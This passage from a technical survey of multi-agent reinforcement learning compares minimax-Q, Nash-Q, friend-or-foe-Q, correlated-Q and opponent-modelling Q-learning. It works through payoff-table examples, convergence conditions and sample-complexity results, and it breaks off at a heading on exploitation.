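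To remedy this, they treated an untried entry as equal to the lowest value the learner has seen for the same action. In the example, this fills the column for X with 150 and 200, and the value of the state rises from 0 to 200, still short of the correct 292. They concluded that without this change the algorithm was "almost useless" in their game. Littman avoided the problem by starting his tables at 1, the value of an immediate goal. An opponent move the learner has never seen then looks harmless, which speeds up early learning but can leave the learner unprepared for that move.

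Uther and Veloso also concluded that minimax-Q should learn better from a random opponent, which tries more of the moves in each state, than from an optimal one. Littman expected a strong opponent to help because it leads play into more useful states, and MM did come out slightly ahead of MR. Both effects are plausible. Frénay and Saerens found that the training partner made little difference to minimax-Q, but their players chose random moves 90% of the time, so even a partner that was learning would have tried nearly every move.

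In his 2019 retrospective, Littman called this dependence on the opponent an important flaw in his experimental design, since an opponent in a zero-sum game has no reason to cooperate. He preferred the guarantee of a later algorithm, R-Max, which builds an explicit model of the game from experience. R-Max assigns the largest possible reward to any state it has not yet visited often enough, which draws the learner to explore that state. Over its whole lifetime, the learner is guaranteed to play noticeably worse than it should on a number of steps that is at most polynomial in the size of the game. An opponent can still keep the learner out of part of the game, but not knowing that part doesn't hurt the learner until play goes there.

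### The cost of the linear program

Minimax-Q solves a linear program at every step, and Littman acknowledged that this requires a lot of computation over what may be millions of steps. In games with alternating turns, the learner can skip the linear program and take the action with the best worst-case value. For simultaneous moves, he suggested that approximate solutions might be enough, because the program for a given state changes only slightly between visits.

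The QL2 algorithm of Frénay and Saerens is of this kind. It keeps a numerical preference for each action and converts these into probabilities. After each step it finds the opponent move that is worst for the mix, then raises the preference for actions that do better than the mix against that move and lowers the others. Starting from an even mix in the payoff table above, the worst move is Z, where action 1 earns 375 and action 2 earns 200, so the learner shifts towards action 1. Once the probability of action 1 passes 0.53, Y becomes the worst move and the learner shifts back towards action 2.

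In the soccer game, QL2 became as strong as minimax-Q at a similar speed, using only arithmetic. It needed a limit on the size of the preferences, and it could fail to converge if that limit was too high or too low. QL2 therefore removes the need for a linear program, but not the dependence on the opponent's moves.

### No reward for facing a weak opponent

If the opponent in the payoff table always plays Y, the safe mix earns 292, the same as against a perfect opponent, although action 2 would earn 450 every time. The soccer results show a similar loss. MR and QR both trained against the random player and won over 99% of their games against it, but QR completed 11,300 games in the time MR took to complete 6,500.

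Neto and Lima (2005) found the same caution when they applied minimax planning to a model of robot soccer. Their method usually settled on a strategy that prioritized keeping the other team from scoring. In Bowling's terms, minimax-Q converges but is not "rational", because it does not find a best response to a fixed opponent. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts it, the algorithm plays the equilibrium strategy "even against exploitable opponents".

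For the same reason, tracking speed hardly applies to a trained minimax-Q learner. The correct Q-table and the safe mixed strategy stay the same when the opponent changes its habits. A sudden change therefore does not make the learner's policy unsafe, but the learner also cannot adapt to exploit the new behavior.

Littman anticipated the objection that a learner could do better by continually adapting to its opponent. He accepted this "to some extent", but replied that an opponent could in principle trick such a learner into learning a poor policy and then exploit that policy. He did not build such an opponent, and suggested it as a topic for research.

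The payoff table suggests when the trick would work. The opponent plays Y until the learner settles on action 2, then switches to X. Compared with the equilibrium value of 292, the opponent gives up 158 each round the learner collects 450 and gains 117 each round the learner still plays action 2 against X. The opponent profits only if the learner keeps playing action 2 after the switch for more than about 1.35 rounds for each round in which it collected 450. Littman's warning is therefore much more serious for learners that adapt slowly than for those that adapt quickly.

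### How much experience an equilibrium takes

The 1996 theorem does not bound how long convergence takes. Lee (2023), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Minimax Q-Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, gave what he believed to be the first such bound for minimax-Q itself. He derived it for turn-based games, assuming a constant learning rate α and independently drawn samples. The expected error shrinks exponentially towards a floor proportional to √α, so a smaller learning rate gives a more accurate final table but slower convergence.

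The bound's constants are too large for practical prediction. For a game the size of Littman's, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the floor is in the billions, although no value in the game can exceed 10. *Deep SOR Minimax Q-learning for Two-player Zero-sum Game* (2025) still described the finite-time analysis of minimax-Q as largely underexplored.

Theorists know much more about how many samples the best possible method needs to find an equilibrium. They usually consider games that last a fixed number of moves H, with S states, A actions for one player and B for the other, and look for a pair of strategies from which neither player could gain more than ε by switching. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the case where the learner has a simulator and can sample the result of any pair of moves in any state.

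The obvious approach is to sample every combination equally often, build an estimated game and solve it. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this takes H⁴SAB/ε² samples. *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model* (2022) introduced Q-FTRL, an algorithm that samples adaptively from each player's point of view and needs only H⁴S(A + B)/ε². With five actions per player, as in the soccer game, A + B is 10 and AB is 25. With 100 actions per player, A + B is 200 and AB is 10,000.

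No method can do substantially better, because Chen and colleagues give a lower bound that replaces the sum of A and B with the larger of the two. The sum is at most twice the larger.

Without a simulator, players have to reach the states by playing. For close relatives of minimax-Q that keep the joint-action table, the number of games needed still grows in proportion to AB. *Improving Sample Efficiency of Model-Free Algorithms for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm of this kind that needs H³SAB/ε² games of H moves each. It stores an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of every joint-action value, while minimax-Q stores only one estimate. It also stores the pair of optimistic and pessimistic state values that have been closest together so far and uses them as a stable reference point. The learner can then use all its data to estimate the large, fixed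 part of the next state's value and needs recent data only for the small part that is still changing.

*Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) matches this total, at H⁴SAB/ε² individual moves, while using less memory and producing a single final policy that depends only on the current state and move number. But its guarantee holds only after about SABH¹⁰ moves. For ten-move games on Littman's grid, that is 190 trillion moves, whereas his players came fairly close to equilibrium in a million steps.

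V-learning algorithms drop the joint-action table, which removes the factor AB in actual play, although their known bounds grow faster with the length of the game. A learner that only has to find an equilibrium can therefore store less than minimax-Q does. The joint-action table is more useful to a learner that is meant to beat a particular opponent and can combine the table with an opponent model.

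## Nash-Q, friend-or-foe-Q and correlated-Q

Assuming the worst works poorly when the players' interests partly agree. Suppose both robots at the doorway are learners with the same payoffs. Each cell of this table gives the learner's reward, then the other robot's.

| | Other robot goes | Other robot waits |
|---|---|---|
| Learner goes | −5, −5 | 10, 2 |
| Learner waits | 2, 10 | 2, 2 |

A minimax-Q learner expects a collision whenever it goes, so it always waits. Two such robots earn 2 each per encounter, a total of 4, but would earn a total of 12 if only one of them went. Games like this, in which one player's gain need not be the other's loss, are called general-sum games. Littman recalled in 2019 that he had been very interested in them but could not work them out. The methods that followed minimax-Q keep its joint-action table and change how the learner values the next state.

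### Nash-Q

Hu and Wellman (1998), in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the worst case with a Nash equilibrium. The learner treats the Q-values in the next state as the payoffs of a matrix game, called the stage game, and assumes that both players will play an equilibrium of it. It needs the opponent's payoffs to find one, so it keeps a second table. Hu (1998), in *Learning in Markov Games with Incomplete Information*, describes the procedure: after each step the learner observes the state, both actions and both rewards, and updates its own table and its copy of the opponent's. For player i (1 or 2), the update is:

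Q_i(s,a,o) ← (1 − α) Q_i(s,a,o) + α [ r_i + γ Nash_i(s′) ]

Nash_i(s′) = Σ_a Σ_o π₁(a|s′) π₂(o|s′) Q_i(s′,a,o)

Here π₁ and π₂ are the two players' equilibrium strategies in the stage game at s′. In a zero-sum game this gives the same values as minimax-Q. With only one agent it is ordinary Q-learning.

The convergence proof for minimax-Q does not carry over, because the equilibrium value is not a non-expansion. For example, in a prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators might earn 3 each, a lone cooperator 0, a lone defector 3.01 and two defectors 0.01 each. Defecting is dominant, so both players earn 0.01. If the two payoffs for defecting fall by 0.02, cooperating becomes dominant and both players earn 3. A tiny error in the tables can therefore cause a large error in the value that the learner passes back to earlier states.

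Hu and Wellman ruled out such jumps by restricting the stage games. Nash-Q converges to equilibrium values, given the usual conditions on exploration and learning rates, if every stage game that comes up during learning satisfies the same one of these two conditions:

- It has a global optimum, meaning a pair of moves that gives every player its highest payoff in the game.
- It has a saddle point, meaning an equilibrium in which a player does no worse if the other player deviates.

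The learners must also always update at that equilibrium. The two prisoner's dilemmas above show why the same condition must hold throughout learning. The version with dominant defection has a saddle point and the version with dominant cooperation has a global optimum, so a learner's values still jump when its tables drift between them. Hu and Wellman's original 1998 result was not precise enough about this, and papers by Bowling, Littman, and Hu and Wellman themselves later corrected it.

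The doorway game satisfies neither condition. Few natural games satisfy either, apart from purely competitive or purely cooperative ones. Bowling and Veloso (2000), in *An Analysis of Stochastic Game Theory for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, add that nobody can predict whether the condition will keep holding during learning, since it must hold for every intermediate Q-table.

### The grid games

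The conditions are sufficient for convergence, but Hu and Wellman (2003) found on two small games in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* that they are not necessary. In both games, two agents start in the bottom corners of a 3×3 grid. Each earns 100 for reaching its goal in the top row, and both lose 1 and stay where they are if they try to enter the same square. In one game the agents have separate goals in opposite corners. In the other they share a goal in the top middle square, and a barrier above each starting square stops half of all attempts to move up.

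The stage games violated the conditions in both cases. Nash-Q still converged every time in the game with separate goals, which has only one set of equilibrium values. It sometimes failed to converge in the game with the shared goal, which has three sets.

The three sets of values come from three equilibria at the first move. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that has the bottom middle square to itself can reach the goal in three moves, which is worth about 98. The other agent's best reply is to try its barrier. It gets through half the time and reaches the goal at the same time as the first agent, so its position is worth about 49. Either agent can take the middle while the other tries its barrier, which gives two equilibria. In the third, both agents head for the middle about 97% of the time and collide repeatedly, and each has an expected value of about 49.

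Hu and Wellman also compared Nash-Q with single-agent Q-learning by training the agents and then testing them. Pairs of Nash-Q learners were more likely to find a jointly optimal path. When only one agent used Nash-Q, both agents still did better than a pair of single-agent learners. This is good evidence that modelling the other player's interests can help two agents that learn together. It provides little evidence about tracking speed, because neither agent faced a trained opponent that then changed its behaviour.

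Nash-Q did much worse in a one-state game with two equilibria. *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Learning Nash Equilibria in N-player General-Sum Games* (2014) reports that in 95% of runs, Nash-Q either oscillated or settled on a strategy that was not an equilibrium.

### Choosing between equilibria

The doorway game has two equilibria in which one robot goes and the other waits. If each robot calculates the equilibria separately and picks the one that is better for itself, both go and lose 5. If each picks the one that is better for the other, both wait and earn 2. In both cases, each robot has calculated a correct equilibrium, but their joint action is not an equilibrium. The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each robot goes with probability 8/15 and earns only 2 on average.

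More experience does not necessarily correct the mistake. In the shared-goal grid game, if each agent always updates at the equilibrium in which it takes the middle square, both value the starting position at 98. They step towards the middle, collide, and update the entry for that pair of moves to −1 + 0.99 × 98, or about 96. This is still far more than the 49 they expect from the barrier, so they try the middle again. The tables have reached a fixed point, and the agents can keep colliding at every step, for a discounted loss of 100.

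Partners with identical interests can fail in the same way. *Rational and Convergent Model-Free Adaptive Learning for Team Markov Games* (Melo and Ribeiro, 2007) gives a game in which three players each choose among three actions. Everyone earns 10 if all three match, 5 if all three differ, and −20 otherwise. If two players aim for one of the best outcomes and the third aims for another, everyone loses 20, even though all three know the payoffs exactly.

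Agents can avoid this if they start with the same tables and break ties by the same rule, but then someone has solved the coordination problem for them in advance. They cannot leave coordination until after learning either, because the value of each state depends on the arrangements at later doorways, and ten doorways in a row with two possible arrangements each allow 1,024 combinations. Bowling and Veloso concluded that a learner has to observe the other players and adapt to them while it is still estimating its values.

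This approach works for partners. Wang and Sandholm's optimal adaptive learning (2002) was the first algorithm to converge with probability 1 to an optimal equilibrium in any Markov game where all players receive the same reward. Melo and Ribeiro pursue the same goal with a player that randomly samples recent moves. If the others seem to have settled on one of the best joint actions, the player joins them. Otherwise it plays a best response to the sample.

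### Friend-or-foe-Q

Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, turned the two conditions for Nash-Q into two separate rules. Someone has to tell the learner in advance whether the other player is a friend or a foe. Against a foe, it values the next state by the minimax step. With a friend, it takes the highest entry in the whole table, on the assumption that the other player will help to reach it:

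V(s) = max_a max_o Q(s,a,o)

In both friend-Q and foe-Q, the learner has to see the other player's moves but not its rewards, so it needs only one Q-table. Both update rules are non-expansions, so the values converge in any game. They are equilibrium values only if the game has a global optimum, for friend-Q, or a saddle point, for foe-Q.

At the doorway, two friend-Q learners each expect the other to yield. They value the doorway at 10, both go, and lose 5. Two foe-Q learners wait forever. In the earlier example, the independent Q-learners ignored each other, and after roughly 120 encounters one went and the other waited.

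A global optimum does not guarantee good play either. In the earlier meeting-place example, friend-Q correctly values the state at 10 but does not determine which place the agents should choose. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (2012) makes the same point about friend-style policies that agents compute independently. In the one-state game where Nash-Q failed in 95% of runs, friend-Q failed in 40%.

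### Correlated-Q

Amy Greenwald and Keith Hall, in *Correlated-Q Learning* (2003), replaced the Nash equilibrium with a correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared random signal recommends a move to each player, and no player can gain by ignoring its recommendation if the others follow theirs. A traffic light at the doorway could provide this signal. A robot that sees green knows the other sees red, so it earns 10 by going and only 2 by waiting. A robot that sees red earns 2 by waiting and would lose 5 by going. If the light favours each robot half the time, both earn 6 on average, three times as much as in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

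Let σ(a,o) be the probability that the signal recommends the pair of moves (a,o). The value of the state for player i is:

V_i(s) = Σ_a Σ_o σ(a,o) Q_i(s,a,o)

For every action a that the signal might recommend to the learner, and every alternative a′, σ must satisfy:

Σ_o σ(a,o) [ Q₁(s,a,o) − Q₁(s,a′,o) ] ≥ 0

The opponent's recommendations must satisfy the same kind of constraint. All the constraints are linear in σ, so a linear program can find a solution. If each player has five actions, the program has 25 unknown probabilities and 40 of these constraints. Like Nash-Q, correlated-Q needs both players' actions and rewards.

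There are usually many correlated equilibria, so Greenwald and Hall tested four rules for choosing one:

- The utilitarian rule maximises the sum of the players' rewards.
- The egalitarian rule maximises the lower of the two rewards.
- The republican rule maximises the higher of the two.
- Under the libertarian rule, each player picks the equilibrium that is best for itself.

At the doorway, the egalitarian rule gives the fair traffic light, while the libertarian rule sends both robots into a collision.

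Greenwald and Hall did not prove that correlated-Q converges. In their experiments on three grid games and a small soccer game, all four versions converged to equilibrium policies. Ordinary Q-learning did not converge in the soccer game.

A learner can calculate a signal that may not be available when the players act. If the two robots value the doorway at 6 but have no traffic light, and each independently goes half the time, they earn only 2.25 on average. This problem did not show up in the experiments, where the learners mostly reached equilibria that needed no signal.

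### An opponent that the learner calculates

These methods use the opponent's observed moves only to decide which Q-table entry to update. They predict the opponent's next move from the Q-tables, either by computing an equilibrium or by assuming that the other player is a friend or a foe.

They therefore cannot track an opponent that changes. Suppose a Nash-Q learner has settled on the equilibrium in which it goes and the other robot waits, but the other robot starts to wait only 30% of the time. Going now earns −0.5 on average, and waiting still earns 2. The joint-action values have not changed, so neither has the calculated equilibrium, and the learner keeps going however often it collides. An independent Q-learner would switch to waiting after enough collisions, and a minimax-Q learner would have been waiting from the start.

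Tesauro, whose own algorithm treats the opponent's strategy as part of the state, listed three assumptions that limit equilibrium methods, including that every player can see all the others' payoffs. A robot may see another robot move, but it can rarely see the other's reward. Friend-or-foe-Q avoids this requirement, but only because it is told in advance whether the other player is a friend or a foe.

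Nash-Q also assumes that all players use the same learning algorithm. An opponent that uses plain Q-learning will not necessarily converge to the equilibrium that a Nash-Q learner has calculated for it.

Tesauro also objects that the players must play game-theoretically throughout learning, including at the start, when their tables are mostly wrong. If all entries are zero, every pair of moves is an equilibrium, and the calculation gives no information about what a real opponent will do.

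### "What is the question?"

Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argued that Nash-Q had a more basic problem than its restrictive conditions. They questioned what problem the algorithm was meant to solve. They accepted the results for zero-sum and common-payoff games, but objected to using Nash equilibrium in other games, both inside the algorithm and as the measure of its success.

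Shoham and colleagues argued that an equilibrium strategy does not prescribe how a player should act in the way that a minimax strategy does. A minimax strategy guarantees a minimum reward against any opponent, but an equilibrium strategy is good only if the other players play the same equilibrium. When there are several equilibria, the players need what they call an oracle to choose one, which raises the question of why the players should use learning to coordinate at all. Even if each stage game had a single obvious equilibrium, the players are in a longer game in which other behaviour may earn more. For example, Q-learners that learn to play Pavlov in the repeated prisoner's dilemma earn 3 a round, while the stage game's equilibrium gives 1.

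Shoham and colleagues then set out four problems that research on learning in games could sensibly address:

- describing how people learn when others are learning too;
- designing learning rules for a team of agents that a single designer controls;
- finding sets of learning rules that are in equilibrium with each other, so that no player would gain by learning differently;
- finding the best learning rule for one agent, given a class of opponents it is likely to meet.

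They preferred the last of these for AI and classed minimax-Q under it as a special case for zero-sum games. They could not fit Nash-Q or its descendants under any of the four.

Fast adaptation is not always an advantage in their preferred problem. In their version of chicken, if one player dares and the other yields, the daring player earns 3 and the yielding player earns 1. If both dare, they earn nothing. Against an opponent that learns to play a best response, the best policy is to dare every time, because the opponent will learn to yield. The faster the opponent learns, the sooner it settles into yielding and earning only 1.

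Hu and Wellman compared Nash-Q with single-agent learners, including in pairs where one agent used Nash-Q and the other was a single-agent learner. This was a small step towards testing a method against a class of opponents. Shoham and colleagues acknowledged such experiments but found them unconnected to any stated goal.

Fuller answers came in 2007, when the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published a special issue on the foundations of multi-agent learning. Wellman co-edited the issue, which was built around an expanded version of the critique. Tuomas Sandholm refined the list of problems. He thought direct algorithms often compute an equilibrium better than learning does, but that learning has a role when the rules of the game are unknown. Peter Stone replied that multi-agent learning was itself the question, since much of it takes place in complex settings that game theory doesn't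 usefully describe.

Sandholm's view of these algorithms as ways of computing an equilibrium suits Nash-Q best. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) takes the same view of most algorithms in this family, rather than regarding them as something self-interested agents would naturally do. If a single program runs both players in a simulator, it has access to all the payoffs and can make both players choose the same equilibrium, so most of the objections no longer apply, although the program still has to find the equilibria.

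### What an equilibrium costs

Nash-Q has to solve a general-sum matrix game at every update, which takes a quadratic program, whereas minimax-Q needs only a linear one. Finding a Nash equilibrium is hard in the worst case, even with two players. In the mid-2000s, computer scientists proved that the problem is complete for the class PPAD, and no known algorithm solves every problem in that class in polynomial time. By contrast, correlated equilibria of a matrix game are easy to find.

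That advantage shrinks in games with many states. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) proves that finding even an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard if strategies may depend only on the current state, even with just two players who take turns. Coarse correlated equilibria are a weaker kind in which a player must decide whether to follow the signal before seeing its recommendation. So no rule for choosing among stage-game equilibria is likely to make correlated-Q both fast and reliable in every game.

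Researchers have found several ways around these limits, each with a drawback. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* allows strategies with threats, in which two players agree on a fair and profitable way to play and each punishes the other for departing from it. In a two-player game that repeats indefinitely, the algorithm always finds an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time, but both players have to follow the strategies it computes.

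Delayed Nash Q-learning, from *PAC Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for General-Sum Markov Games* (2020), keeps Hu and Wellman's conditions and adds a bound on how much experience it needs. It only ever lowers its estimates, and the proof requires that lowering a game's payoffs never raises its equilibrium value. This holds for global optima and saddle points but not in general. In the prisoner's dilemma above, lowering two payoffs raised the players' equilibrium reward from 0.01 to 3. *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning* (2021), in which learners take advice from existing policies, proves convergence under weaker assumptions than Hu and Wellman's, though part of its argument still relies on a global optimum or a saddle point.

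The broadest guarantees are for weaker solutions than Nash equilibrium. Jin, Liu, Wang and Yu (2021) showed that V-learning, which needs no joint-action table, also finds approximate correlated equilibria in general-sum games that last a fixed number of moves. V-learning avoids the hardness result because the resulting strategies may depend on the move number and on shared random numbers. *Satisfaction Paths in Markov Games* (2026) describes reaching a Nash equilibrium in Markov games as a remaining key challenge when players update their strategies separately.

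## Counting the opponent's moves

Minimax-Q and the equilibrium methods calculate what the opponent ought to do, and the learner follows that calculation whatever the opponent actually does. A learner with a joint-action table could use the opponent's past moves instead. Uther and Veloso built such a method in 1997, in a paper published in 2003, and called it opponent modelling Q-learning. They wanted to exploit the opponent's mistakes, which minimax-Q ignores.

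### The algorithm

The learner stores the same values Q(s,a,o) as minimax-Q, plus a count C(s,o) of how often the opponent has chosen each move in each state. The counts give it an opponent model:

p(o|s) = C(s,o) / Σ_o′ C(s,o′)

Each step then goes as follows.

1. In state s, take the action with the highest expected value, Σ_o p(o|s) Q(s,a,o). With a small probability (5% in Uther and Veloso's experiments), take a random action instead.
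2. Observe the opponent's move o, the reward r and the next state s′, and add 1 to C(s,o).
3. Value the next state at V(s′) = max_b Σ_o′ p(o′|s′) Q(s′,b,o′).
4. Update Q(s,a,o) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a,o) + α [ r + γ V(s′) ].

Suppose the opponent in the minimax-Q example's payoff table has so far played X 20% of the time, Y 30% and Z 50%.

| Learner's choice | X (20%) | Y (30%) | Z (50%) | Expected value | Worst case |
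|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 500 | 150 | 375 | 332.5 | 150 |
| Always action 2 | 175 | 450 | 200 | 270 | 175 |
| Safe mix (53% action 1) | 346 | 292 | 292 | 303 | 292 |

The learner takes action 1 and values the state at 332.5. With no immediate reward and γ = 0.9, it passes 299 back to the previous state, whereas minimax-Q would pass back 263.

A move that the opponent never plays has a weight of zero, so the untried entries in its column don't affect the state's value, whereas in minimax-Q they could keep it at zero. But the learner will be unprepared if the opponent starts to use the move. Small counts are also unreliable. If the opponent plays Y on the learner's first visit to a state, the formula puts the probability of Y at 100%. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2019) reduce this problem in *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* by adding imaginary counts at the start.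 With one for each of the three moves, a single observation of Y raises its probability only to 50%.

The method computes one weighted average per action instead of solving a linear program. On Littman's soccer grid it would store 3,800 counts in addition to the 19,000 joint-action values. The learner has to see the opponent's moves, which an independent Q-learner does not. Unlike Nash-Q and correlated-Q, it does not need the opponent's rewards.

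Storage becomes a problem with several opponents. Three opponents with five moves each have 125 combinations of moves per state. Gallego and colleagues reduce the model to 15 probabilities by assuming that the opponents act independently of each other in each state, but the Q-table still needs an entry for every combination.

In Uther and Veloso's soccer-like game, this learner ended up stronger than both Q-learning and minimax-Q, though Q-learning learned slightly faster at first.

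### Fictitious play

Game theorists call this way of choosing actions "fictitious play". George Brown introduced it in 1951 as a procedure for computing equilibria. Two players repeat a one-state game whose payoffs both know, and each plays the best response to the frequencies of the other's past moves. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that these frequencies converge to an equilibrium in any zero-sum game with finitely many moves. An opponent-modelling Q-learner does the same in every state, except that it has to estimate the payoffs as it goes.

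Robinson's theorem covers only the frequencies of moves, not the individual moves. Suppose two players use fictitious play at rock-paper-scissors, both start with rock, and both break ties in favour of rock. They then play paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times and so on, with each run two rounds longer than the last. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives exact formulas for the counts. After 900 rounds each player has chosen rock 280 times, paper 300 times and scissors 320 times, close to a third each. Both players then choose rock for the next 61 rounds.

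Researchers took decades to work out how fast the frequencies converge. In rock-paper-scissors, the gap to equilibrium after t rounds shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/2), and Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that it shrinks at least that fast in every zero-sum game. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) gives an exception, but it depends on breaking ties between equally good moves in whatever way slows convergence most. Wang then constructed a game with ten moves per player where the only tie is in the first round and the rate is t^(−1/3). The game links three copies of rock-paper-scissors so that play spirals in one copy for a while and then jumps to the next, and each copy cancels some of the progress made in the others.

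*Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) extends the construction to every rate of the form t^(−1/k), using (k + 1)² − 5 moves per player. With 76 moves, k is 8, so halving the gap takes 256 times as many rounds. These games are designed to make fictitious play converge slowly, whereas games with random payoffs seemed to follow Karlin's rate in Daskalakis and Pan's simulations.

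Outside zero-sum games, the frequencies may never settle. Lloyd Shapley gave the standard example in 1964, a version of rock-paper-scissors in which draws are as bad as losses. From some starting points the players cycle forever, and each run of the same move is longer than the last by a roughly constant factor, so the frequencies keep swinging. Wang notes that the frequencies converge in some special classes of games, such as those where one player has only two moves.

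Players may do badly even when the frequencies converge. In the example with the two meeting places, each agent gets 10 if both choose the same one. Suppose the agents start at different places and each returns to its starting place whenever its counts are tied. In the second round, each goes to the place where it saw the other, so they swap. The counts are now tied, so they swap back. They miss each other in every round, although each visits both places half the time, as in the game's mixed equilibrium.

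### Partners who count each other's moves

Breaking ties at random is enough to end that pattern. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, assume random tie-breaking in their version of the method for partners who receive the same reward. Their joint-action learner keeps a value for every pair of moves and counts its partner's moves, as Uther and Veloso's does. Their games have only one state, so the learner need not value a next state. They compared pairs of joint-action learners with pairs of independent learners. Both kinds picked each action with probability proportional to exp(value/τ) and lowered the temperature τ over time to reduce exploration.

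Claus and Boutilier first tested both kinds of learner on the meeting-place game, in 100 trials of 50 rounds. Both learned to coordinate quickly, and the joint-action learners were only somewhat more likely to be coordinating after a given number of rounds. Claus and Boutilier thought this unsurprising in retrospect, because a joint-action learner averages the values in its table, weighted by how often its partner has made each move, before it acts. The result is roughly the number that an independent learner estimates directly.

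Two harder games punish partners for failing to coordinate. In the climbing game, both agents receive the amount shown for their pair of moves:

| | Second agent plays A | Second agent plays B | Second agent plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent plays A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| First agent plays B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| First agent plays C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The penalty game has two best outcomes and a penalty k, which is zero or negative:

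| | Second agent plays A | Second agent plays B | Second agent plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent plays A | 10 | 0 | k |
| First agent plays B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| First agent plays C | k | 0 | 10 |

While its partner is still choosing at random, the first agent in the climbing game averages about −6.3 from A, −5.7 from B and 1.7 from C, so A looks worst even though it is the best move. Both agents therefore start by favouring C and earn 5. The first agent then discovers that B earns 6 as long as its partner stays with C. Eventually the second agent also switches to B, and they earn 7. They stay there because if either one moved to A, both would get −30.

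When agents play randomly in the penalty game, A and C look worse than the safe move B whenever k is below −8. Claus and Boutilier found that joint-action learners reached one of the best outcomes less often as the penalty grew, and that independent learners showed the same general pattern.

They did not report how often joint-action learners find the best outcome in the climbing game. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat tested independent learners in *A study of FMQ heuristic in cooperative multi-agent games*, running 500 trials of 5,000 rounds each with the exploration method that gave the best results. Ordinary Q-learners ended at the best outcome in 12% of trials in the climbing game and 64% in the penalty game with k = −100.

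Claus and Boutilier also argue that both kinds of learner will almost surely reach some equilibrium, provided that their learning rates and exploration shrink in the right way. That equilibrium is not guaranteed to be the best one, and reaching it can take a long time. The climbing game shows why joint-action learners can be slow. Suppose the second agent has seen its partner play C 100 times before the partner changes to B. For the second agent, playing B earns 7 against B and 0 against C, while playing C earns 6 against B and 5 against C. Based on its counts, the second agent will not change to B until it has seen more than 500 plays of B.

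A joint-action learner does have an advantage that these experiments did not use at first. Its table contains the entry 11, so it has the information to recognise that it has settled for less. Claus and Boutilier tried three ways of using this in the penalty game with k = −10:

- The optimistic rule values each action at the best result it could bring if the partner matched it, much as friend-Q would. It did badly, because A and C look equally good and nothing helps the partners choose the same one.
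- The weighted rule multiplies that best result by the estimated chance that the partner will play the matching move. It reached a best outcome every time.
- The combined rule takes the average of the best result and the ordinary expected value. It also reached a best outcome every time and earned more along the way.

For example, suppose the partner plays B 90% of the time and each of its two other moves 5% of the time. The expected values are 1.8 for B and 0 for A, so an ordinary learner has no reason to leave B. The combined rule scores A at 5 and B at 1.9, so the learner keeps trying A. Claus and Boutilier considered these experiments preliminary.

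Independent learners can be optimistic too. In *Reinforcement Learning of Coordination in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, Kapetanakis and Kudenko (2002) gave each action a bonus based on its highest reward so far and how often it had brought that reward. Their learners almost always found the best joint action without seeing each other's moves, and in the tests by Matignon and colleagues the method succeeded in every trial of both games. But when each pair of moves in the climbing game gave one of two rewards at random, with the same average as before for all but one pair, the method succeeded in only 21% of trials. A joint-action learner can tell a noisy reward from a partner's mistake because it sees which move its partner made.

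Counting also helped in a larger cooperative task. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer's textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests it on a grid where agents gather items, some of which they can only pick up together. Over 50 training runs, joint-action learners with counted models needed about 500,000 steps on average to reach the best joint policy, compared with about 600,000 for independent Q-learners. The textbook attributes this modest gain to less noisy updates. The opponent in this test was a partner learning by the same method.

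### What the counts assume

The model p(o|s) is accurate only if the opponent's choice depends only on the current state and its policy does not change over time. Uther and Veloso justified the first assumption by arguing that an optimal player in a Markov game needs only the current state. That argument is reasonable for an opponent that has finished learning, but their experiments used opponents that were still learning.

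Gallego and colleagues prove that the update converges if the opponent is stationary. Their proof treats the opponent's move as part of the state, so its next move is one more random part of the transition. Averaging over fixed probabilities and taking the maximum are both non-expansions, so discounting shrinks the errors as it does in minimax-Q. If the probabilities change, the update's target changes too, and the proof no longer holds. They point out that a realistic adversary will also be learning, and most of their paper is about modelling the opponent as a learner.

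Against a stationary opponent, both this method and independent Q-learning find a best response, so the opponent model can only help the learner find it sooner.

When the opponent changes strategy, old counts delay the learner's response. Suppose the learner has visited the state in the payoff table 1,000 times and the opponent, after playing X, Y and Z at the frequencies given, switches to playing Y every time. The learner keeps taking action 1 for another 209 visits, earning 150 each time, when action 2 would earn 450. If the switch comes after 10,000 visits, the delay is ten times as long. Giving recent moves more weight shortens the delay but makes the model noisier.

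An opponent that reacts to the learner's own moves causes a different error that more data will not correct. Suppose the opponent in a prisoner's dilemma copies the learner's previous move. A learner with a single state counts how often the opponent has cooperated, but it defects whatever the count, because defecting scores more against either move. It scores 1 a round forever, when it could score 3 by cooperating. Adding the previous round to the state solves this but makes the table larger. Gallego and colleagues suggest separately estimating the effects of the state, the learner's last move and the opponent's last move, then averaging the estimates, so that the model's size grows only in proportion to the number of things the opponent might remember.

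### Exploiting and being exploitable

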